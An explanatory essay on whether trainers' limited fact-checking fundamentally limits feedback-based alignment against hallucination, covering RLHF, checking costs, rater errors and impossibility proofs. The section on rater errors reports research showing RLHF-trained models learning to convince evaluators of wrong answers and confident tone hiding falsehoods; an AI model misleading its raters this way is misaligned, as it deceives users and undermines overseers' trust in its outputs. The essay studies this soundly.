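# Whether human trainers' inability to check every fact is a fundamental limit on feedback-based alignment

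## The question and the training method behind it

A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. Developers first train the network on a large amount of text. They then adjust it with the help of people, called trainers, annotators or labellers, who write examples of good answers or rate the network's own. This later stage is a main tool of alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend. Users want true answers, among other things.

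Language models still hallucinate, meaning that they state plausible falsehoods as fact. Trainers can mark down a false statement only if they notice it, and they cannot check every claim a model might make. Coverage, the share of those possible claims that trainers have checked, will always be tiny. Since ChatGPT's release, some researchers have seen low coverage as a limit that no amount of human feedback can overcome, while others have expected models to learn from a checked sample how to behave on unchecked facts.

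### How developers make a chatbot

For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai. They told it to answer only if it knew the date. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the true date is in autumn. A birthday is an arbitrary fact that nobody can work out from other facts, so the question is useful to follow through each step of training.

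The first step is pretraining, which Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, explains in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun* (2024). The network receives the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Training shifts those probabilities towards the token that came next in the passage. To write, the network picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. LeCun puts the training text at around 10 trillion tokens, which would take a person 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day.

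OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that no sentence in the training text is labeled true or false. Spelling mistakes disappear as models grow because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays don't follow any. If Kalai's birthday appears often in the text, the model will probably reproduce it. If it appears once or never, the model still produces a date, because it has learned what an answer to a birthday question looks like. No trainer takes part in this step, so nobody can catch the error.

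In supervised fine-tuning, the next stage, trainers write example answers and the model learns to imitate them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is the best public description of the method, and describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, ChatGPT's sibling. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and used about 13,000 prompts (users' requests, or imitations of them) with human-written answers. If Kalai's question were among them, a trainer could look up the date, or fail to find it and write "I don't know". Checking is easiest at this stage because the trainer writes the claim. But the lookup covers only one man's birthday, and it can backfire. If the model didn't learn the date in pretraining, the example trains it to state dates without any basis.

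The contractors then ranked answers that the model had written. For each of some 33,000 prompts a contractor put between four and nine answers in order, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. From these pairs the developers fitted a reward model, a second network that gives any answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). The scores translate into predicted choices by a simple formula:

probability that a trainer prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, A) − r(x, B)))

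Equal scores mean even odds, and a 2-point lead for A means the trainer should choose A about 88% of the time. Fitting the reward model means adjusting the scores to make the trainers' actual choices as probable as possible.

A trainer ranking answers about Kalai might see the three wrong dates and an admission of ignorance. A trainer who looks up the birthday will rank the admission first. One who doesn't cannot tell whether any of the dates is right, and may well prefer any of them to an answer that gives the user nothing. Working conditions in 2022 made trainers more likely to skip the lookup. Ouyang and colleagues told their contractors to put helpfulness above truthfulness when labelling training data (they reversed the order for the final evaluation), and to save money they had only one person label most comparisons. At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful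 and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, did not expect their crowdworkers to do much fact-checking. The workers often preferred answers containing web addresses that did not work, though they could have checked an address with one click.

The last step is reinforcement learning. The model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty for moving too far from the fine-tuned model keeps it from producing odd text that happens to score well. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 prompts for this step, none with human labels. Suppose the model now answers Kalai's question with 15 June. No person reads the answer. The reward model scores it based on what trainers tended to like in similar answers, and cannot check the date against birth records. Trainers can judge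 the model's new answers only if the developers send them out for ranking and repeat the cycle.

The whole sequence, from ratings to reinforcement learning, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers have since varied it. Kalai and colleagues list versions in which an AI system does the rating and versions that learn directly from preferences, without a separate reward model.

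Ouyang and colleagues called human supervision of every task "prohibitively expensive" and relied on generalisation, meaning correct behaviour on cases absent from the training data. They found some generalisation on prompts from customers whose data they had held out of training. InstructGPT made up information in 21% of cases, against 41% for GPT-3, the model they had started from. These figures come from tasks such as summarising, where the prompt contains the facts and an invention can be checked against them. They don't show how often the model invents an answer when the prompt contains nothing to check against, as when a user asks for someone's birthday.

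### The dispute of 2022 and 2023

ChatGPT's launch note already listed false answers among its limitations. OpenAI (2022) gave three reasons why they were hard to fix. Reinforcement learning had "currently no source of truth". Training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions that it could answer correctly. And supervised training misled the model, because the ideal answer depends on what the model knows while the example reflects what the human trainer knows. (John Schulman, who helped to build ChatGPT, put this mismatch at the centre of his own account of hallucination.)

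Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, was much more hopeful. The journalist Craig S. Smith interviewed him for an article on hallucination that IEEE Spectrum published in March 2023, and HackerNoon published the edited conversation as *An Interview with Ilya Sutskever, Co-Founder of OpenAI*. Sutskever saw "quite a high chance" that human feedback would "address hallucinations completely". Smith objected that an army of trainers seemed an inefficient way to teach a model about reality. Sutskever answered that pretrained models already know what they need to know about the world, and that trainers teach them how to behave, with AI tools doing most of the work. He hedged, though, by asking whether the model would really learn and answering "let's find out".

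His answer fits facts that the training text repeats many times, but it fits Smith's own experience less well. ChatGPT had correctly described Smith as a journalist but credited him with awards he never won. Pretraining could not have supplied the names and dates of those awards, since there were none, so feedback would have to stop the model from inventing them even though no trainer had ever looked Smith up.

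LeCun disagreed. He had written on LinkedIn in February 2023 that human feedback could mitigate language models' tendency to make things up but could not fix it. According to Turing Post's summary of the Spectrum article, he likewise held that repeated human feedback would not be enough and that the fault lay in the architecture. When the article appeared, LeCun (2023) said the debate was about whether AI systems need grounding in reality or can learn from language alone, which is a wider question than what trainers can check.

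By August the argument had reached the general press. O'Brien (2023), in *Tech experts are starting to doubt that ChatGPT and A.I. 'hallucinations' will …*, quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who expected the problem to be much reduced within about two years. The linguist Emily Bender told O'Brien that it was not fixable. She predicted that even if developers tune models to be right more often, the remaining errors will probably be in obscure matters, where readers are least likely to notice them. Trainers would also be least likely to notice errors there.

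### LeCun's argument from the long tail

LeCun gave a fuller version in 2024, when Lex Fridman asked him how far hallucination was a fundamental flaw. He started with the length of answers. If every token has some chance e of taking the text outside the set of reasonable answers, and those chances are independent, then an answer of n tokens stays reasonable with probability (1 − e)^n. With e at 1% and n at 100, that is about 37%. LeCun himself called independence a very strong assumption, and it fails wherever a model recovers from a slip. His case against feedback is separate, and explains why he thinks fine-tuning cannot correct the drift:

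1. People ask many similar questions, so developers can collect data on perhaps 80% of them and fine-tune the model to answer those well.
2. The rest form a long tail, an enormous number of questions that each come up rarely, and developers cannot fine-tune for all of them.
3. A model behaves properly on prompts from its training and on similar ones. On other prompts it produces "complete nonsense".
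4. Feedback therefore yields something close to a giant lookup table, which anyone can break with a prompt from outside it.

LeCun's 80% is a guess ("80% or whatever"), and his argument doesn't depend on the exact share. Counting the possible prompts shows that the tail is too long to cover, and Ouyang and colleagues would agree. But his conclusion depends on models failing outside the covered set, which is an empirical claim that counting prompts can't establish. Language models are trained on only a tiny fraction of possible English sentences, yet they spell and punctuate new ones correctly.

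LeCun's exemption for similar prompts makes the matter harder to settle, because someone has to decide what counts as similar. A question about Kalai's birthday looks almost exactly like a question about anyone else's, but the answer does not carry over from one person to the next. The habit of giving the date if pretraining supplied it reliably, and otherwise admitting ignorance, might carry over. LeCun also counts pretraining text as covered, so his covered set is far larger than the set of claims that trainers have checked, and a model can be right about many facts that no trainer checked.

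As evidence, LeCun pointed to prompts with a random string of characters added, and to English questions with a few words swapped for foreign ones. Fridman replied that the random strings took a model outside what it was designed for, and asked what fraction of the prompts people are likely to write would break it. On the podcast, LeCun answered by returning to the size of the long tail of possible prompts, and gave no figure. Failures on strange input are a real weakness, but they are poor evidence of how a model handles a plainly worded question about an obscure person.

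InstructGPT provides examples for both sides. Over 96% of its training data was in English and little of it concerned computer code, yet the model could answer questions about code and sometimes followed instructions in other languages, though it often replied in English. But when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it accepted the premise and offered several theories. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that too few training prompts had contained false premises for the model to learn to reject them. They chose these examples by hand, so the examples don't show how often the model succeeds or fails. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) adds that a reward model can generalise badly even from correct labels, so the failure LeCun predicts is possible, but this doesn't show that it is common.

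### What feedback has to achieve, and what would count as a limit

LeCun and Sutskever were partly talking about different jobs for human trainers. One possible job is to supply facts, which the lookup table fairly describes. If a trainer corrects Kalai's birthday from 15 June to the right date, the correction helps only with questions about Kalai. Even a thousand checked birthdays give no information about the next one, so for arbitrary facts, checking only a small share directly limits accuracy.

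Sutskever had in mind something closer to a rule about when to assert anything. The same rule would apply to every person and date, so a modest number of checked cases might teach it, provided that the model's internal state differs between dates it has learned and dates it is making up. Recent models show how much such a rule could reduce errors. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The later gpt-5-thinking-mini made about a third as many errors, answering 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstaining on 52%. OpenAI does not attribute the change to human ratings, so the figures don't show whether trainers can teach the rule.

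People can also use human judgement to certify that a finished model's error rate is below a stated level. For this they can check a sample of its answers, as long as the sample resembles real use and the checkers are right. Certification doesn't improve the model by itself, so a model with a certified error rate of 2% will still give some users a wrong birthday.

"Fundamental limit" can be read more or less strictly. In the strictest sense, it means that no number of human ratings would be enough, even with an unlimited budget and perfectly careful raters. Ouyang and colleagues made a weaker claim when they called full supervision prohibitively expensive. Their claim depends on how much time and money each check takes, which researchers have measured and which may change.

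Casper and colleagues use "fundamental" in another sense. They call a problem with RLHF fundamental if overcoming it would take a method that is no longer a form of RLHF, though they describe the boundary between fundamental and tractable problems as soft. They class raters' careless mistakes as tractable and the trade-off between the cost and quality of feedback as fundamental. A problem can be fundamental in this sense and still be easy to fix by other means. For example, a search tool could find Kalai's birthday, which ratings could not supply. OpenAI's launch note described a gap of this kind, which it said existed "currently".

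Whether the limit is fundamental in the strict sense depends on whether a model must answer every question correctly or only avoid giving false answers. If nobody recorded a person's birthday, no training method can supply it, and OpenAI accepts in a post that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no answer that anyone could find. In the same post, OpenAI says hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

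## What human fact-checkers cost and what they miss

Ouyang and colleagues called human supervision of every task prohibitively expensive but gave no price for checking a fact. For *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) hired people to check biographies written by chatbots, claim by claim, and recorded the cost and how often two checkers agreed. The chatbots date from early 2023 or before, so their scores are out of date. The checkers' job has changed less, since a person checking a claim still has to find a source and read it.

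### Checking a biography claim by claim

ChatGPT's sentences held 4.4 pieces of information on average, and in 40% of them only some of the information was right. Min and colleagues therefore worked with atomic claims, short statements that each contain one piece of information. One sentence in their data listed three television programmes in which Ylona Garcia had supposedly appeared. It broke down into eight claims, and the checkers found support for her appearance in one programme but not in the other two. They marked as irrelevant the claim that the second programme is a television show, because it mattered only if she had been in it.

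Min and colleagues asked InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI (a chatbot with a search engine) for biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages, spread evenly over five levels of fame and four regions of the world. InstructGPT listed the claims in each biography, and annotators corrected the list, splitting some claims and merging others. A second group then compared every claim with English Wikipedia and labelled it supported, not supported or irrelevant. These checkers were freelancers who advertised fact-checking as a skill and had passed a two-hour test, so they were probably better at checking facts than most people who rate chatbot answers.

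A biography's score is the share of its claims that are supported. A model's score is the average over its biographies, excluding prompts it declined to answer. InstructGPT scored 42%, ChatGPT 58% and PerplexityAI 71%. Irrelevant claims also lower a score, so the scores don't translate directly into error rates. About 32% of ChatGPT's claims had no support in Wikipedia, and another 10% were irrelevant.

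ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure, and PerplexityAI's fell by half even though it could search the web. Scores also fell from the beginning to the end of a biography. Min and colleagues suspected that biographies open with facts such as nationality and profession, which are common in the training text, and that early errors lead to later ones. A trainer who checked only the opening lines would therefore overestimate the answer's accuracy.

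The method assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), a later open-source version, keeps these assumptions. Min and colleagues chose biographies because they come close to meeting these conditions. Two people checked each claim in a tenth of the data, and they agreed on 96% of InstructGPT's claims, 90% of ChatGPT's and 88% of PerplexityAI's.

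About 70% of the disagreements came from claims that turned out to be debatable. Gerhard Fischer, for example, is widely known as the inventor of the metal detector, and the title of his Wikipedia page calls him an inventor, but he only brought the device to market. Plain mistakes by a checker explained 21% of the disagreements, or about 2% of all claims. That figure leaves out any mistake that both checkers made. *Bridging the Gap* (2023), a survey of research on human feedback, warns that annotators who all agree may still be wrong, because people share the same biases.

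Checkers also make mistakes where Wikipedia has gaps. Min and colleagues searched the whole web for 30 of ChatGPT's unsupported claims about rarely mentioned people and found that 3 were true. With a sample this small, the real share of true claims could be anywhere from about 2% to 27%. Even at 27%, the 16% score for the most obscure people would rise only to about 39%, so gaps in Wikipedia can't explain most of the drop.

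Invented facts can take longer to check than wrong ones. If a chatbot gives the wrong year for an event, one sentence in Wikipedia contradicts it. If it credits an actor with a film she never made, no single sentence contradicts it, and the checker has to read the whole page to notice that the film is missing. In a sample of 30 PerplexityAI claims that checkers had rejected, 7 were of this kind. The checkers had wrongly rejected another 3, typically because the information was on another page.

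### What full coverage would cost

Checking one biography cost $4. ChatGPT's biographies contained about 35 claims each, so each claim cost 11 to 12 cents to check. At the freelancers' rate of $15 to $25 an hour, $4 paid for 10 to 16 minutes of work, or 17 to 28 seconds per claim. The freelancers could work this fast partly because everyone the biographies described had a Wikipedia page, and each checker handled three biographies of the same person in one batch.

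These prices allow a rough estimate of what it would take to check one biography for everyone in a given group:

| People covered | Claims checked | Cost | Full-time working years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33,207 (one for each prompt in InstructGPT's ranking data) | 1.2 million | $130,000 | 3 to 4 |
| 1 million | 35 million | $4 million | 80 to 130 |
| 8 billion | 280 billion | $32 billion | 640,000 to 1.1 million |

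The cost per biography, the number of claims and the wages come from Min and colleagues, and the 33,207 prompts come from Ouyang and colleagues. The other figures are assumptions. They are 1 million people well known enough to have an encyclopedia page, 8 billion people alive (a rough figure), and 2,000 hours in a working year.

If every one of InstructGPT's ranking prompts had asked about a different person, and the trainers had checked every claim in one answer to each, they would have covered 3.3% of the million people and 0.0004% of the 8 billion. The real coverage was much lower. Only about 12% of the prompts were open questions, which a model has to answer from what it learned in training, and these ranged over every subject. OpenAI also filtered the training prompts for personal information, which probably removed many questions about private individuals. The trainers ranked whole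 answers, so their labels did not record which claims were false.

"Prohibitively expensive" overstates the cost in the middle row. A large AI company could pay $4 million, and that would cover checks on some little-known people, because even the most obscure people in Min and colleagues' sample had Wikipedia pages. Price alone doesn't explain why trainers don't check claims about such people.

The figure in the bottom row is too low because most people have no Wikipedia page, and a checker would have to look for records that may be private, scattered or missing. Some claims would take hours to check, and no amount of money would settle others. ChatGPT scored worst on the least-documented people, so checkers are most needed where they have the fewest sources to consult.

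Checking one biography per person would also leave claims unchecked, because a chatbot may make different ones when it gets the same prompt again. That doesn't matter for a fact like Kalai's birthday, since a trainer who knows the real date can reject every other one without another search. But a trainer who finds that the journalist Craig Smith never won a particular award would still have to check the next award a chatbot claims he won. The table also leaves out places, events, companies and everything else that people ask about.

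These costs are for supplying or correcting facts one at a time. If trainers only have to teach a model when to answer and when to abstain, the 1.2 million claims in the top row might be more than enough. Developers can also use machine checkers, which cost less than people. Min and colleagues used one to score 6,500 biographies that would have cost $26,000 to check by hand.

### Errors that checkers let through

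The table treats every checked claim as correctly checked. That is roughly fair for specialists who have a good source and 15 minutes per biography. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) studied crowdworkers, who did much worse. They looked for errors in news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides written by several language models, with instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They received 60 pence for each pair of answers, and the median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical worker spent less than three minutes on each pair. In that time the worker also had to look for repetition, irrelevance, formatting mistakes and several other faults.

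Hosking and colleagues suspected that a confident tone makes people less likely to notice a false statement. To test this, they told the models to write some answers with authority and others with caution and uncertainty, and did not show the crowdworkers these instructions. They then carefully checked 300 of the answers themselves to estimate the true error rate. With no instruction about tone, the crowdworkers reported factual errors in 4.3% of answers and the researchers in 20.3%. For assertive answers, the crowdworkers' figure fell to 2.2%, while the researchers' rose to 24.6%. The gap was smallest for cautious answers, where the crowdworkers reported errors in 7.1% and the researchers in 12.5%.

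The researchers' own figures are rough. The 300 answers covered five writing styles, about 60 each, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% could easily be chance. Hosking and colleagues also admit that their judgements were not strictly unbiased. But neither problem is nearly large enough to explain a gap between 2.2% and 24.6%. Even for answers in the normal tone, the crowdworkers reported only about a fifth as many errors as the researchers.

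A separate group of workers rated the same kinds of answers for overall quality from 1 to 5, using their own criteria. These ratings are closer to the ones that go into a reward model. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the rating more than any other fault, and a factual error lowered it much less. Assertive answers tended to get higher ratings (a correlation of 0.68). The penalty for factual errors may look small partly because Hosking and colleagues relied on other crowdworkers to identify the errors, and those workers missed most of them. The effect on training is much the same whether raters overlook a false statement or notice it and don't mind. A reward model trained on such ratings would probably give a higher score to a wrong birthday stated confidently than to "I don't know".

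Hiring more crowdworkers on the same terms would not solve this, because errors do not cancel out when most people make them in the same direction. Hosking and colleagues thought that a selected group of trained, better-motivated annotators might reduce the problem. Min and colleagues used such annotators, but they cost about ten times as much per answer as a crowdworker in Hosking's study.

Raters' weaknesses matter more once a model trains on their judgements. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how well people could judge a model's answers before and after the model was trained with RLHF. In the first task, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose one of two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right, too little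 to read the whole passage. In the second task, the model wrote a computer program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, using their own test cases if they wished. Wen and colleagues knew the right answers and paid the evaluators more for correct judgements.

RLHF hardly improved the models' accuracy, but it raised the evaluators' approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points. To see whether wrong answers had become more convincing, Wen and colleagues looked at questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. On the reading task, evaluators accepted 41% of the wrong answers before RLHF and 65% afterwards. In a second version of the reading experiment, which used a reward model trained on ordinary users' ratings of chatbots, the share of wrong answers accepted rose from 47% to 70%. On the programming task, it rose from 30%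 to 48%.

The evaluators tried at least as hard after RLHF as before. They used the full three minutes in both cases, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model. Their judgments were close to guessing from the start. With two possible answers, random guessing is wrong half the time. In the first version of the reading task, the evaluators were wrong 43% of the time before RLHF and 58% afterwards, which is worse than guessing.

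Wen and colleagues also trained models with the true answers as the reward. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled evaluators far less often, so the damage came from errors in the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself. But giving trainers more time may not be enough to get correct labels. The first reading experiment used a reward model built from judgements made without a time limit, and the trained model still became better at persuading evaluators than at answering questions.

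Some features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to unchecked facts. The models were small, with about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). The reward for programming came from two simple automatic tests, which Wen and colleagues chose to imitate the way their evaluators checked programs. Most importantly, the evaluators had everything they needed in the passage or the program. A trainer checking a birthday has to look it up, but the answer is a single date with little room for argument, so the trainer will then see whether it is right, however confident it sounds. A confident tone can still do harm by discouraging the trainer from looking it up.

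### Tractable or fundamental

Casper and colleagues label a problem tractable, as opposed to fundamental, if better practice within RLHF could deal with it. Their list has no entry for facts that nobody checked, but six of its entries cover some part of the problem:

| Problem | Label | Reason for the label |
|---|---|---|
| Raters make simple mistakes for lack of time, attention or care | Tractable | Better working conditions and quality control help |
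| Raters don't see all the relevant information | Tractable | Developers can show them everything the model can see |
| Raters judge difficult tasks badly | Fundamental | Human intelligence is limited |
| Models can mislead raters | Fundamental | People will always be fallible |
| Better feedback costs more | Fundamental | Good and varied examples take more effort |
| Reward models can generalise badly from correct labels | Fundamental | A finite sample cannot perfectly represent endless possible cases |

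A trainer who could have looked up a date but didn't has made a simple, tractable mistake. Min and colleagues' checkers made few visible errors once they had enough time and a good source. Missing information is harder to remedy. Showing the trainer what the model sees doesn't help with the question about Kalai's birthday, because the model sees only the question. The trainer needs an outside source, which developers can provide only if one exists.

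Casper and colleagues' entry on difficult tasks fits unchecked facts poorly. They mostly mean future systems whose work is too complex for people to judge, whereas looking up a birthday takes no special intelligence. They add that raters may be unable to do the necessary research in practice even when the information exists. This describes the long tail of obscure facts, but it is an argument about cost.

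Better checking costs more money, as it does with any method that pays people to check things, but that doesn't tell us how many errors will remain at a given budget. At Min and colleagues' price of about $4 per biography, checking biographies of a million people would cost $4 million. Whether that many is enough depends on what the checks are for.

The argument from finite samples is correct, but it applies to everything a model learns, including spelling. The label "fundamental" is right for arbitrary facts such as birthdays, but the argument doesn't show how well a model that learns a rule about when to abstain will apply it to new cases. Casper and colleagues call this entry marginal and write that better sampling "can and should" address it. They also describe simple mistakes as something people can reduce but never eliminate, yet they label those tractable. Their labels therefore reflect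 a judgement about how much improvement is likely, which their stated reasons don't determine.

Wen and colleagues' results, published a year later, support the claim that RLHF can teach models to mislead raters. It is less clear whether this has to happen. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes that developers model what a rater believes and interpret the feedback accordingly. The paper cites an earlier experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Raters watching on video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. If developers know that a rater thought the hand was holding the ball, they can treat the approval as a reward for grasping, so the mistake does no harm.

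Lang and Forré show mathematically when this would work. They assume that a rater judges behaviour by adding up the value of its features, such as whether the hand holds the ball, and that developers know which features the rater believes are present. Developers can then work out what the rater values, except for some ambiguity that more feedback of the same kind would not remove. The ambiguity disappears if the rater's beliefs, across everything they see, vary enough to cover all the combinations of features that can occur. The work is theoretical so far, and its proposal for using existing AI models to model the rater's beliefs is only preliminary.

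Even a perfect model of a trainer's beliefs would help with only part of the problem. Suppose a trainer approves 15 June as Kalai's birthday because the answer sounds certain. Developers who knew this could conclude that the trainer wants correct dates and mistook this one for correct, but they would still need another source for the real date.

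## What the proofs of unavoidable error establish

Researchers have proved in several ways that language models must make errors under certain conditions. Cheaper checking, better checkers or a larger budget would not invalidate these proofs, but some of their conditions no longer hold once people start rating a model's answers.

### Writing true statements and recognising them

Kalai and colleagues prove that a base model, meaning a network fresh from pretraining, will make errors if it can't tell valid statements from false ones, even when its training text is error-free. Some models never err, such as one that always writes "I don't know" or one that only recites error-free training text. The proof therefore relies on the fact that pretraining pushes a model to match the training text as a whole.

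The proof uses these quantities:

- V is the set of valid statements, including "I don't know", and E is the set of errors, meaning plausible falsehoods. |V| and |E| are the numbers of statements in the two sets.
- p(x) is the probability of statement x in the kind of text that the training data comes from. Errors have probability zero.
- p̂(x) is the probability that the model writes x.
- err is the model's error rate, the sum of p̂(x) over all errors.

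Kalai and colleagues then imagine a test, which they call Is-It-Valid. Half of the test statements come from the text, so they are valid. The other half are errors picked at random, all equally likely. The model needs no extra training to take the test. It accepts a statement as valid if p̂(x) is above 1/|E| and rejects it otherwise. The share of test statements that it misjudges is err_iiv, and the result is:

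err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The quantity δ measures how far the model departs from the text. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to all the statements it accepts and the total probability of the same statements in the text.

A model can make two kinds of mistake on the test, and the proof links each to the errors it writes:

1. The model accepts an error. It then writes that error with probability above 1/|E|, while the error makes up only half of 1/|E| of the test. Accepted errors therefore add at least twice as much to err as to err_iiv.
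2. The model rejects a valid statement. Suppose such statements make up 30% of the text. Rejected statements must then make up about 30% of what the model writes, give or take δ. Valid ones can fill only a little of that, because there are at most |V| of them and the model writes each with probability 1/|E| at most. Errors fill the rest.

### One unknown birthday

When a user asks a question, V and E contain the possible answers to it. For Kalai's birthday, E holds 364 wrong dates, and V holds the right date and "I don't know". Suppose that writers who mention his birthday always give the right date. The formula then gives these results for four possible models, with 0% wherever the bound is negative:

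| Model's answer | err_iiv | δ | Lowest error rate the bound allows | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the 365 dates, all equally likely | 50% | 0% | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| Always the right date | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Always "I don't know" | 50% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Always 15 June | 50.1% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

The top row describes a base model that never saw the birthday and has no reason to prefer one date to another. The model that abstains departs completely from the text, where writers give a date, so the bound no longer rules out zero errors. The model that always answers 15 June departs just as far and is always wrong. A model has to depart from the text to avoid errors about a fact it never saw, but some departures don't reduce errors.

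### Facts that appear once

To extend the argument from one person to a whole population, Kalai and colleagues treat each birthday as an independent random draw. If a person's birthday is missing from the training text, nothing the model learned can depend on it, so the date could just as well be drawn after training ends. Whichever dates the model accepts, it will misjudge half of the test statements about that person on average. The overall error rate therefore depends on what share of birthday statements are about people whose birthdays were missing from the training text.

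Nobody can directly count the people whose birthdays are missing from the text, but Alan Turing found a way to estimate their share, which I. J. Good published in 1953. The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next observation will be something new as the share of past observations that occurred exactly once. The reasoning is that if one birthday statement were removed from the text, it would be about somebody new to the remaining text only if that person's birthday appeared nowhere else.

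Suppose a text contains ten birthday statements, eight about Einstein and one each about two other people. Two of the ten are about people mentioned only once, so we would estimate that 20% of further birthday statements will be about someone new. Ten statements are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the same reasoning works for a large text. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a base model should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong.

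The 20% is slightly rounded. In full, with sr for the share of one-offs and N for the number of training examples, the bound for birthdays is:

err ≥ sr − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The bound holds with a probability of at least 99%. With δ at zero and a 20% share of one-offs, the minimum error rate is about 19% for a billion examples. It is about 8% for a million, because the estimate is less certain with fewer examples.

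The errors can all concern people the model has never seen, rather than those who appear once. Kalai and colleagues describe a model with δ at zero that memorises every date it has seen, even once, and guesses only about everyone else. With a billion examples its error rate is at most about 20%, so the bound is nearly exact. The rate also counts statements rather than people, so in the small example two of the three people appear once but account for only 20% of the statements. Users who ask about obscure people more often than the training text mentions them are likely to see more errors.

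Adding admissions of ignorance to the training text would not solve the problem. For an unseen person, the memorising model outputs "I don't know" as often as writers admit ignorance, and outputs a guess the rest of the time. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) therefore reject the idea that error-free text with abstentions would prevent most hallucinations in pretrained models, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

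*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) first made the link to one-off facts. Its example was a post about a woman who ate a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. If half of such posts appear only once, about half of the posts that a base model writes in this style should be false. The paper's bound did not cover questions or "I don't know" as an answer. It also subtracted 300 times the ratio of facts to possible falsehoods, which is negligible for sandwich stories but 82% for birthdays. If 20% of birthdays appeared only once, the bound would therefore have given no information about them.

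Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for base models to hallucinate about facts that appear repeatedly in their training text, such as book and article titles, or to get arithmetic wrong. Those errors have other causes, such as a model too small to store everything or badly suited to the task. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3, but the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 reliably counted one. A better model can fix an error of that kind, but not a wrong birthday when the correct one was never in its training text. The proof doesn't assume any particular architecture, so it doesn't support LeCun's view that the architecture is to blame for such errors.

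### What feedback does to the bound

Pretraining keeps δ small because it rewards a model for giving text the right probabilities. If the statements a model accepts have too much total probability, scaling their probabilities down improves its score, so training tends to remove the excess. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead rewards answers that people rate highly. OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show good calibration (agreement between confidence and accuracy) before reinforcement learning and worse calibration afterwards. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes this as a general pattern, in which instruction fine-tuning and RLHF harm calibration even when accuracy improves.

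These tests check whether a model that is 70% confident is right 70% of the time. They don't measure δ, which compares what the model writes with its training text. A model could judge its own confidence perfectly, say "I don't know" whenever it is unsure, and still have a large δ, because "I don't know" is rare in that text.

The inequality applies to any model, including one trained with feedback, as long as the trainers haven't supplied the missing birthdays. In the example with a billion training examples, an error rate of 2% would require a δ of at least 17%. The theorem therefore sets a minimum for how far feedback must move the model away from imitating text. It doesn't show that feedback can't move the model that far, and it doesn't include the number of facts that trainers have checked.

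Kalai and Vempala themselves warned readers not to conclude that hallucination is inevitable. Kalai and colleagues point out that anyone could build a system that answers without hallucinating by using a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and saying "I don't know" to everything else. They attribute many of the errors that survive later training to tests that reward guessing.

Feedback can also make a model worse, for example by training it to always answer 15 June, so worse calibration after RLHF is not evidence that the model makes fewer errors.

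### A truth that contradicts every model

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, make a claim that covers every method of training. They treat a model as a computer program that turns each question into an answer, and the truth as a function f that gives each question one correct answer. In their sense a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it differs from f on at least one question. Their proof adapts an argument by the mathematician Georg Cantor:

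1. Take any list of models that a program could generate, with every stage of each model's training as a separate entry. One such list contains all existing language models.
2. Number all possible questions.
3. Choose f so that its answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, its answer to question 2 differs from model 2's answer, and so on.

Every model on the list is then wrong about at least one question. A small change to the proof makes every model wrong about infinitely many. The correct answer to question 10, for example, must now differ from the answers of all the first ten models.

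*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) restates the argument and adds that neither reinforcement learning nor a second model that corrects the first can eliminate error. The theorem therefore applies to models trained with human feedback, but the errors it predicts don't come from gaps in human checking. They would occur even if trainers never made a mistake, because in Xu and colleagues' setting the training examples come straight from f and developers can use as many as they like.

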